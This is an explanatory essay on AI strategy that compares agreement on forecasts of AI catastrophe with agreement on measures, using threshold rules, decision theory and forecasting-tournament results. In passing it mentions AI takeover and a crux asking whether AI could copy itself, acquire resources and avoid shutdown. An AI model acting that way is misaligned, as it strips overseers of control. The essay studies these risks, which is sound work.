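# Agreement on Forecasts and Agreement on Action in AI Strategy

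## Agreeing on a forecast and agreeing on an action

AI strategy is the work of deciding what governments, companies and researchers should do about AI systems more capable than today's. People who work on it disagree widely about when such systems will arrive and how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Yet many of them favour some of the same measures, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, and monitoring the chips that developers need to build them. Some conclude that the disagreement about forecasts matters less than it seems to, because people now agree on what to do.

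Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% and another puts it at 20%, a gap about as wide as researchers have measured between real groups of forecasters. Their forecasts might move closer together as they argue, which is *belief convergence*. They might also come to favour the same measures, whatever their forecasts, which is *action convergence*. Either can happen without the other. When should two people whose forecasts differ this much act the same way?

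A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one produces a very long list of numbers, the *model weights*, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training also requires *compute*, meaning computing power and the chips and data centres that supply it. *Timelines* are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, often *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system able to do most of the work that people now do. An *existential catastrophe*, as defined in *Beyond Existential Risk* by the research organisation Forethought, is either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. People in the field call their probability of such an outcome *p(doom)*, though some count only extinction, while others also count a future in which humans survive but permanently lose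 control. Each person's estimate depends on their *worldview*, a connected set of beliefs about how AI will develop, what could go wrong and which institutions deserve trust.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody takes a given action, and L the size of the loss. The expected loss is then pL. The action costs c and cuts the probability by a fraction r, so that p falls to p(1 − r). Anyone who acts pays c for certain and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. Acting is the better choice when

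c + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > c/(rL).

The right-hand side is the *threshold probability*, the probability of harm above which the action is worth its cost. Because it does not contain p, two people who agree about the cost, the effect and the stakes have the same threshold, even if their forecasts differ widely. They should act alike whenever both forecasts fall on the same side of it.

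Suppose L is 100,000 units. A measure that costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk has a threshold of 1/(0.1 × 100,000), or 0.01%. Both people's probabilities are above that, so both favor the measure. A measure that costs 1,000 units and halves the risk has a threshold of 1,000/(0.5 × 100,000), or 2%. Only one person's probability is above that, so they disagree. If halving the risk cost 15,000 units, the threshold would be 30%. Both probabilities would be below it, and the two people would agree not to act.

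| Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Expected saving at 0.1% | Expected saving at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 10 (act) | 2,000 (act) |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2% | 50 (decline) | 10,000 (act) |
| 15,000 | 0.5 | 30% | 50 (decline) | 10,000 (decline) |

Medicine has used a rule of this kind for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Pauker and Kassirer derived one threshold for testing a patient and another for treating. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when the patient probably does not have it, because the disease is lethal and calls for quick action, but they want near certainty before starting toxic chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Two doctors who disagree about the odds of malaria can therefore easily prescribe the same treatment,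 while a smaller disagreement about the lesion could lead them to different decisions about chemotherapy. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) divides the harm of the treatment by the product of its relative risk reduction and the harm of the disease, which is equivalent to c/(rL). It also includes a weight for how much the patient minds the treatment's harms compared with the disease's, and doubling that weight doubles the threshold.

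The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In his model, the best level of spending, as a share of consumption, is the product of how strongly the risk responds to spending, how large the risk is, and how much people value their remaining lives. Low-end guesses for the three give 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of consumption. The 180 comes from US agencies' practice of valuing a life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. So even a 1% forecast, which is low by the standards of many who work on AI risk, can justify very large sums.

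But the risk is only one factor in the product, so a person can accept the risk and still decline to spend because they doubt that spending would reduce it enough. Jones ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs, and Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that optimal spending averaged slightly above 8% of GDP but was zero in about a third of the runs. In those runs, either the risk was negligible or the spending would have achieved too little. These figures depend on the input ranges Jones chose, including an extinction risk between 0 and 2%.

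The online question *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* raises the case of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate rose from about 5% to more than 10% without any obvious change in what he would recommend. By the numbers above, his recommendations should not change, because 5% and 10% are on the same side of all three thresholds. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* goes further and argues that the list of worthwhile projects would look much the same at any probability between 1% and 99%.

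This is partly right. People with very different forecasts can rank measures against the same risk in the same order, because the expected saving per unit of cost is prL/c and p multiplies the saving from every measure equally. But they will disagree about how far down the ranking to go and how much money to take from other problems to pay for it. A commenter on the post who works on setting priorities objected that forecasts are critical to setting budgets. The commenter also made the more damaging point that whether an action is good or bad can depend on the forecast, as with racing to build AGI before someone else does.

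### When an action lowers one risk and raises another

Many AI measures can cause harm, but the simple rule counts only the resources an action takes. Racing ahead might reduce the chance that a hostile power gets AGI first while raising the chance of an accident. Slowing down might do the opposite. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

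In such cases, the action adds a probability a of a second disaster of size M. Acting now makes sense only when prL > c + aM, so the threshold becomes (c + aM)/(rL). Suppose the earlier measure that cost 1 unit and cut the risk by a tenth also adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of another equally bad disaster, an expected harm of 100 units. The threshold rises from 0.01% to 1.01%, so acting no longer makes sense for the person who puts the risk at 0.1%. That would be true even if the measure were free, because the threshold would still be 1%.

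The person at 20% still supports the measure, but only given that estimate of the side effect. If they came to think that the measure added 3 percentage points, the expected harm would be 3,000 units against an expected saving of 2,000, and they would oppose it even though their p(doom) had not changed. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a measure does more good than harm, as well as about how large its effect is. A person who cannot tell whether an action does more good than harm faces *sign uncertainty*, and lowering the action's price does little to win their support.

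Anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots but also cause bleeding, are a familiar example. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a broad consensus on treating patients for at least the first three months after a clot. Agreement is easy in that period because another clot is very likely without the drug, and that risk is much larger than the risk of bleeding. After three to six months, the risk of a new clot drops substantially, and whether to continue depends on weighing it against the risk of bleeding.

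### The same forecast, different actions

People can also share a forecast but favor different actions, sometimes because their values differ. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a technology that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last (log utility), the best choice is to run the technology for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive and carries a one-in-three chance that they do not. If extra consumption loses its value faster, at a standard setting for greater risk aversion, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. Jones says the annual risks are made up, but they are the same in both cases, so the gap between the two answers comes from the difference in values. The forecast also matters, since at a 2% annual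 risk the best choice in both cases is to stop immediately.

People may also differ over whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might extend that to 1,400 years by curing disease and ageing. If launching it now carries a risk x of killing everyone, launching still gives a higher life expectancy than never launching as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, a delay is often worthwhile, though usually one of less than ten years. Someone who also gives weight to future generations could accept all these probabilities and still oppose the launch. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist stance of Bostrom's paper abhorrent.

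In practice, values may explain less than such models suggest. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks three debates about AI into their premises and finds that, on existential risk, the speakers disagreed about causes and predictions but hardly at all about which outcomes were desirable. Three debates are a small sample, but one disputed point was whether humanity's record of finding countermeasures carries over to risks that allow no second chance, which is partly a dispute about what works.

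People who give the same probability of doom can disagree about what would work to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner show in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that a figure near 20% can come from someone who gives even odds to every step in the argument, or from someone who thinks that transformative AI is inevitable but that humanity has some chance of controlling it. It can also come from someone who thinks such AI is probably uncontrollable but will most likely be well aligned, that is, have goals that suit ours. The third person has little reason to fund better means of control, but for the second they may be the best option available. In the terms of the rule, these two people agree on p but disagree about r.

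The same paper notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have given figures of roughly 10–25% in interviews and have kept building AI. According to Gilson, Jones explains this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company reasons that its own restraint would change little and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it should stay in the race. Such a company could, without contradicting itself, support a slowdown that bound every company but reject one that bound only itself.

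Trust also divides people. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, as quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Another Anthropic researcher voiced similar fears while still employed there, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Their probability estimates may have differed, but sharing the same alarm was not enough to settle whether to stay.

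### Four questions to put to each case

Endorsers are in *nominal agreement* when they agree on the name or general description of a measure but have different measures in mind. *Substantive agreement* is agreement on a specified measure, including when it applies and what it may cost. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is the extreme case of nominal agreement. Its single sentence ranks preventing extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It names no measure, so a person who wants a research fund and a person who wants a worldwide ban can both sign it.

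*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper addressed to one of the largest AI research conferences, argues that people who disagree fundamentally about AI can still agree on basics such as better measurement. Its example is the International Scientific Report on AI, which found high-level consensus that experts should judge greater openness by its "marginal" risk, roughly the risk it adds to what already exists. The experts still dispute how large that risk is, and they have not agreed on whether a developer should publish a given model's weights.

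Support for a measure that requires almost no sacrifice is weak evidence of anyone's views, because a probability of 0.01% is enough to justify it, and almost any forecast is higher than that. Support is better evidence when the measure involves a delayed release, lost revenue or a law with penalties, provided that the people who agreed to it are the ones who bear the burden.

A claim that people with different forecasts support the same measure needs forecasts on record from the same people who endorse it. If everyone who endorses the measure puts the risk near 20%, their agreement needs no special explanation, and it isn't evidence of whether someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would endorse it. The endorsers' reasons matter too, since people may want the same thing for reasons that contradict each other, which the philosopher Philippe Mongin called *spurious unanimity*.

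A change in forecasts can end agreement on some measures but not others. If the person at 20% drops to 1%, they should still support the measure with a threshold of 0.01% but abandon the one with a threshold of 2%. A change in timelines can also upset an agreement, even if p stays the same, because it alters what a measure can achieve. For example, a chip-tracking system that takes ten years to build does nothing about a catastrophe that comes in five.

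## How incompatible reasons can support the same action

Two people can both be above the threshold for supporting an action for reasons that cannot both be true. Suppose a government proposes a national AI project. One person wants faster progress and expects the project to deliver it. Another wants slower progress and expects government bureaucracy to get in the way. Both would vote for the project, but at least one of them will not get the result they want. Their agreement therefore may not give anyone else a reason to go ahead.

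### The case for settling the action first

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls an agreement *incompletely theorized* when people agree on a result, and on a narrow reason for it, but not on any deeper theory. Some people who want to protect endangered species believe that humans have duties to nature. Others think the species keep ecosystems stable, or that obscure plants and animals may one day yield medicines. Together they can pass a law without settling which of these reasons matters most.

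Another of Sunstein's examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others urged them to pick sentences for their deterrent effect, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in a sentence to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on both theories and started from the average sentences judges had imposed, giving specific reasons wherever it departed from them.

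Agreements like this let people with little time reach a decision. The losing side also loses less, because a narrow ruling does not reject its philosophy and it may win the next case. The same should hold in AI strategy, where someone who expects slow progress could back a security standard without endorsing anyone's forecast of catastrophe. But Sunstein concedes that agreement is "no guarantee of a good outcome". For instance, the average of past sentences could perpetuate the ignorance or prejudice of the judges who imposed them.

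The species example is also easier than many AI cases, because all three reasons for protecting a species can be true together. If the ecologists are right, a person who cares about medicines still has a reason to protect the species. The two supporters of the national AI project, however, have reasons that cannot both be true.

The philosopher John Rawls described a related idea, the *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and moral philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for reasons found in their own view. Sunstein explains that Rawls was more interested in how people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstractions. Sunstein is mainly interested in the reverse, and agreement on particular cases is closer to substantive agreement on a measure.

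In 2021, AI governance researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed incompletely theorized agreements for AI policy. They wanted to bring together people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who worry about far more capable future systems. They thought such agreements were suitable when a dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

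Stix and Maas argue partly from history. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA, and scientists united against anti-ballistic missile systems helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left the public with a caricature of the field. These cases suggest that experts have more influence when they unite. They are weaker evidence that people with conflicting reasons can unite, since Stix and Maas do not show that the biologists or the missile scientists had conflicting reasons.

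Their AI examples are more relevant. A norm of caution about publishing research might appeal both to someone worried about misinformation now and to someone worried about the open release of much more powerful systems later. Limits on AI tools that shape what citizens see and believe might appeal both to a critic of today's surveillance and to someone who fears that a future regime could use such tools to lock in its values indefinitely.

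Stix and Maas concede three weaknesses:

- **The agreement may be brittle.** People who skip the argument about reasons do not find out where their agreement stops. Suppose the two supporters of cautious publication agree to withhold a model, and someone then invents a reliable detector for machine-written text. The person worried about misinformation may now want to release the model, while the other still does not.
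- **It may close a debate too early.** Two groups that hurry to adopt one policy might both have come to prefer another if they had kept talking.
- **It may cover only a vague principle.** A certification scheme with named safety tests tells developers what to do. A statement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development" does not, and it may also discourage people from arguing about what the principle means.

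Vague wording can still be useful. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes agreements on abstract phrases such as freedom of speech as crucial to making constitutions. American legislators have also created large agencies by agreeing only that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable". Courts and agencies have the authority to supply the missing detail in those cases, but usually no one has that authority for a joint statement about AI.

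Stix and Maas also admit that their proposal to set forecasts aside rests on a judgement that AI issues are urgent and that the underlying disputes are hard to resolve. Someone with long timelines might reject the claim of urgency, so support for the proposal can itself depend on a forecast.

### Testing actions before settling forecasts

People who plan for floods and droughts have a more developed procedure. In the World Bank paper *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014) contrast it with the usual practice, which they call "agree-on-assumptions". In the usual practice, the parties settle on a forecast and then work out which option is best under it. Because everyone knows the assumptions will largely determine the answer, people press for assumptions that favor the option they already want.

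Kalra and colleagues use the example of a $20 billion system to protect New Orleans from the strongest hurricanes. On one set of assumptions, the benefits are worth $1.3 billion if planners discount the future at 7% a year and $6 billion if they use 3%. When Kalra and colleagues also vary how often the storms occur, how much damage they do and the side effects of building the defences, the benefits range from $0.6 billion to $92 billion. Planners could argue for years if they had to agree on the assumptions before deciding whether to build the system.

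In an "agree-on-decisions" process, analysts list the options and the uncertain conditions before anyone has to say which conditions are likely. They then calculate how each option performs under many combinations of those conditions and look for the circumstances in which it fails. The parties can revise the option and test it again.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, used one such method on its long-term plan. Climate projections for the region ranged from a 19% fall in winter precipitation to an 8% rise. Analysts tested the plan in 200 futures and found unacceptably high costs in 120 of them. The plan was especially vulnerable to drier conditions, reduced access to imported water and less water seeping into the ground. The agency made the plan more flexible and added near-term improvements to recycling and the storage of surplus water, which cut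 the number of high-cost futures to 25. Kalra and colleagues report that the process helped build consensus even among customers who were dubious about climate change.

A sceptic could accept those results because they showed what would happen if the climate became drier, without assuming that it would. Nobody had said that all 200 futures were equally likely either, so the fall from 120 futures to 25 does not measure a fall in risk.

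At the end, decision makers must return to likelihood and ask whether the remaining failures are probable enough to justify paying for a different option. In a similar study on regulating Lake Superior's outflow, analysts tested the plans first and then estimated how plausible the damaging climates were. Even the two best plans failed under some quite plausible changes, so the study board recommended a programme for adapting the rules later.

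The method also requires a way to calculate what an option would do in a given future. Water engineers have models for this. In AI strategy, people often disagree about whether a measure would work even after they have specified the future in detail. Analysts can treat that dispute as another uncertain condition, but as they add disputed conditions, fewer options will probably do well in every case.

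### When two disagreements cancel out

The water agency's customers could at least be expected to want a reliable supply at a low cost. Philippe Mongin considered people who disagree about which outcomes are good as well as which are likely. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997 and published in 2015, he imagines that an international organisation is willing to pay for a bridge between a poor country, L, and its fast-growing neighbour, T.

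One group in L wants the country's old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to bring in enough goods, people and techniques from T to end it. Everyone else in L values the old way of life. They think their country is too small to interest T's businesses, so they expect the bridge to make life only a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation should give their unanimity no weight.

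Mongin challenges the *Pareto principle*, the rule in economics that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. He argues that an outside judge needs a reason to rank the bridge above no bridge, and that people's preference for it is not enough. The judge has to look at why they prefer it. But the two groups' reasons conflict, so the judge cannot accept both. If the judge accepts one group's reasons, the ranking rests on those reasons rather than on unanimity. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the case for it needs a basis other than the groups' agreement.

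Some invented numbers show how the disagreements cancel. Suppose a measure affects two people, A and B, as follows, compared with doing nothing:

| Person | Effect in state 1 | Effect in state 2 | Person's probability for state 1 | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −20 | 0.9 | +7 |
| B | −20 | +10 | 0.1 | +7 |

A expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. B thinks state 2 has a probability of 0.9, so B also expects 7. For the national AI project, state 1 could be a world in which the project speeds up AI, which A wants and B fears.

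Now suppose both assign the same probability, q, to state 1. A expects 10q − 20(1 − q), or 30q − 20, which is positive only if q is above 2/3. B expects −20q + 10(1 − q), or 10 − 30q, which is positive only if q is below 1/3. No value of q satisfies both conditions. At q = 0.5, each expects to lose 5. Whichever state occurs, one person gains 10 and the other loses 20.

Mongin shows that, in a standard theory of rational choice, if two people disagree about probabilities and rank one pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many possible actions that both would support for opposite reasons. People can therefore agree on an action in this way without making any error of logic, though the result does not show how many real proposals are like this.

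The economists Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) offer a test for this in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. An action has *no-betting Pareto dominance* over the alternative if everyone affected prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is at least one belief they could all hold and still all prefer it.

The name comes from cases like a bet on the price of oil. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. Both are happy to bet a dollar against each other, but no single probability makes the bet attractive to both. The measure in the table fails for the same reason.

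A start-up deal can pass the test even if the parties disagree more sharply. Agnes has an idea that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose a $1 million investment if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90% but will not risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts it at 30% but agrees to invest the $1 million for half the profit. Barry gains on average if the chance of success is above 1/6, and Agnes does if it is above zero. They could therefore still make the deal if they came to agree on 30%, 90% or any figure in between.

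Gilboa and colleagues also prove that the test can be applied without knowing what the parties believe. A suitable shared belief exists if and only if, for every set of weights on the people affected, their weighted gains and losses add up to a positive total in at least one state. In the table above, equal weights of one half give a total of −5 in both states, so there is no such belief. The members of an AI coalition could similarly look for one forecast under which they would all still want the measure, and if they cannot find one, they are in effect betting against each other.

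Passing the test is weaker evidence, because nobody has to hold the shared belief. In another of the paper's examples, Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2. Their joint investment benefits only Abigail in state 1, only Bart in state 2, and both in state 3. The investment passes because both would want it if all three states were equally likely, even though both consider state 3 impossible. Gilboa and colleagues reply that if people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so they might all be wrong.

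That is reasonable, but they acknowledge a loophole: anyone can make a bet pass the test by adding a state in which the action brings everyone eternal bliss. The parties therefore have to agree in advance on which states to include. The loophole is a serious problem for AI, where it is easy to describe a future so good that almost any route to it would look worthwhile.

People can also reach a spurious agreement when they have the same uncertainty. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians considering a reform that gives one of them +30 in one state and −70 in another, and gives the other politician the reverse. Both think that the probability of the first state could be anything from 20% to 80%. Neither is willing to say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each would expect to gain 10 at one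 end of that range, the first politician at 80% and the second at 20%. At any single probability, their expected results average a loss of 20.

So even an agreement not to rule something out can be spurious, which matters in a field where people often want to keep their options open. Kurata and Nakamura avoid this problem by giving weight to unanimity only where people agree on which of the relevant outcomes are better.

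People can still legitimately act together without sharing their reasons. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions get their legitimacy from the people, and he does not think that spurious unanimity undermines democratic sovereignty. L's citizens are entitled to vote for their bridge, but their unanimity is not evidence that it will do good, and it may not last. Once the bridge opens, one group will probably discover that it was wrong about the effects and wish that nobody had built the bridge. Stix and Maas worried about this kind of brittleness, and it is a bigger problem here because a bridge is hard to remove.

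### When people share values

Agreement is better justified when A and B value every outcome alike and differ only in their forecasts, because it then always passes the no-betting test. A supports the action given A's forecast, and B, who has the same values, would also support it given that forecast.

A stronger result follows from the way people calculate expected value. Let the possible outcomes be numbered 1 to n, and let vᵢ be how much better or worse the action is than doing nothing in outcome i. A gives outcome i a probability of pᵢ and B gives it qᵢ. A's expected value is V(p) = Σpᵢvᵢ, and B's is V(q) = Σqᵢvᵢ. Now take any average of the two forecasts, with weight w on A's and 1 − w on B's, where w is between 0 and 1. Its expected value is

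V(wp + (1 − w)q) = Σ[wpᵢ + (1 − w)qᵢ]vᵢ = wV(p) + (1 − w)V(q).

If V(p) and V(q) are both positive, the right-hand side is positive too, so an action that is worthwhile at both forecasts is worthwhile at every average of them.

A measure that costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of losing 100,000 units has a net expected value of 9 units for a person who puts the risk at 0.1% and 1,999 for a person who puts it at 20%. Weighting their estimates equally gives a risk of 10.05% and a net expected value of 1,004. Any other weighting also gives a positive value, so a government that trusts both people to some degree can adopt the measure without deciding how much to trust each.

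How often this applies to AI depends on how far people share values. The three debates analysed in *Why They Disagree* are mildly encouraging, since the speakers on existential risk disagreed mostly about causes and predictions. Someone who cares only about people alive today and someone who gives great weight to future generations could easily be in the position of the two groups in L.

The result also applies only to averages of whole forecasts, which include each person's estimate of the action's effects. Suppose the cheap measure might cause a second disaster, also costing 100,000. One person puts the original risk at 20%, thinks the measure would halve it, and expects the measure to add a 9% chance of the second disaster. By that person's estimates, the measure saves 10,000 and costs 9,001, for a net gain of 999. The other person puts the original risk at 0.1%, thinks the measure would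 remove a tenth of it, and expects no side effect, for a net gain of 9.

A mediator might average each number separately, which gives a risk of 10.05%, a reduction of 30% and a 4.5% chance of the second disaster. The measure then saves 3,015 and costs 4,501, so it looks harmful on balance even though both people support it. Averaging this way ignores the fact that the person who expected the large side effect also expected a large benefit. Averaging the two complete forecasts keeps those beliefs together and gives a net gain of 504.

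New evidence can also move both people's forecasts outside the range between their original ones. If they learned something that brought both estimates of the risk below 0.01%, neither would still find the cheap measure worth taking. Sometimes they already have the evidence and only need to combine it, as in Mongin's example of an urn with many black balls and a few white ones.

Suppose one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both draw white. Each then estimates the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Each reasons that the other probably drew black, which would make the total one, and so gives an even total a probability of only 10%. Any average of their forecasts is also 10%, even though the total is in fact two. If they shared the same values and were considering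 an action that succeeds only when the total is odd, both would support it and it would be certain to fail.

They could correct this without describing the balls. If each heard that the other thought an even total unlikely, each could work out that the other had drawn white, and both would change their minds. But if they stopped talking once they noticed that they wanted the same action, they would go ahead with it.

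## How far apart forecasts of AI timelines and catastrophe have stayed

People who disagree about AI may each hold evidence that the other side lacks. If so, a long enough discussion should bring their forecasts closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has tried this twice.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. AI experts worked alongside *superforecasters*, generalists with excellent records in forecasting contests. Both groups had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

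### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for concern. The institute ran a second project in April and May 2023, partly to test this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an *adversarial collaboration*, in which each side has to describe the other's view fairly and say what evidence would change its mind.

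The project had 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to give figures above 10%. Because the organisers picked people for their disagreement, the important result is whether the gap between the groups shrank. Its size is weak evidence of how opinion divides in the field as a whole.

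Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Some people's p(doom) also includes a permanent loss of control, but this definition does not.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

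| Group | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the concerned group's median and the sceptics' median fell from about 25 percentage points to about 20. But the concerned group's mean was a little over 50 times the sceptics' mean at both the start and the end, because the sceptics' mean fell too.

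Persuasion explains little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth moved some probability from extinction to a takeover by AI, which is hardly more optimistic. Only one cited something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, one corrected a typing error, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

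The three who cited the public response also show one reason forecasts are hard to compare. In the threshold rule, p is the risk if nobody takes the action under discussion, but a forecast of catastrophe already includes what the forecaster expects governments and companies to do. Two people could agree on how dangerous AI would be without regulation and still give different forecasts because only one of them expects regulation. And someone whose forecast falls because they now expect a law to pass has no reason to stop supporting that law.

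Under the rule, the eight weeks settled very little. The median members of the two groups came to agree about measures with thresholds between 20% and 25%, which neither would now support, and about measures with thresholds between 0.10% and 0.12%, which both would now support. They still disagreed about measures with thresholds between 0.12% and 20%.

Several sceptics nonetheless found their own forecasts alarming. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance. These remarks are some evidence that people with different forecasts can agree on action, and they come from people whose forecasts are on record. But neither person named a policy, and the second claim holds only for measures that would be justified even at a risk below 1%.

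### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and might shift people's forecasts for 2100. A perfect crux would make both groups' forecasts identical once they knew the answer. For example, the groups might agree that a certain AI ability would bring a 50% risk of catastrophe and that there would be no risk without it, and disagree only about whether AI would have the ability by 2030.

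The project found no question whose answer would close most of the gap between sceptics' and concerned participants' forecasts of AI catastrophe. One of its best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant differed by 22.7 percentage points. Learning the answer would reduce that gap by about 5% on average, to 21.48 points.

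A numerical example from Rosenberg and colleagues helps explain why the effect is so small. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks some alarming development has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the sceptic's forecast rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the forecast falls to 0.41%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two forecasts average out to the original 1%. This is an informative question by the project's standards, but even if the development happens and the sceptic's forecast more than triples, it remains far below 20%.

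The concerned group cared most about questions on alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about questions on lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for both groups. A strong crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among trusted peers would signal surprising new evidence, though it could also be deference.

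These differences rested on assumptions that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the group had to rely on such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain at length why it will happen. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned group's argument had failed to persuade people chosen for their good judgement.

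The second reader makes the stronger case, because a long argument isn't reliable just because it is needed. But the superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political questions that were settled within two years, and nobody knows how much of that skill carries over to forecasts for 2100.

### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, misaligned AI halving the population, and human well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one of these harms, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

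The sceptics and the concerned group also agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

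The sceptics doubted that great cognitive ability would give AI control of the world within decades, though they did not think AI would stay weak or be safe. Some argued that AI would also need strong physical capabilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. They also thought that killing every human would remain difficult and that society would respond to the danger in time.

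The thousand-year question changed both the period and the kinds of harm, and another of the project's questions helps to separate their effects. It kept the 2100 deadline but asked only whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The medians were 32% and 1%. These are proportionally much closer than 20% and 0.12%, but the gap is still very large, so the dispute is about more than whether a few people would survive. The longer period probably accounts for much of the agreement on the thousand-year question, though including low well-being may account for some of it too.

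That makes the agreement less useful for deciding what to do now. If a sceptic spread the 30% evenly over the thousand years, only about 2 percentage points would fall before 2100. Someone who expects most of the danger after 2200 can reasonably leave much of the work to people who will know more.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

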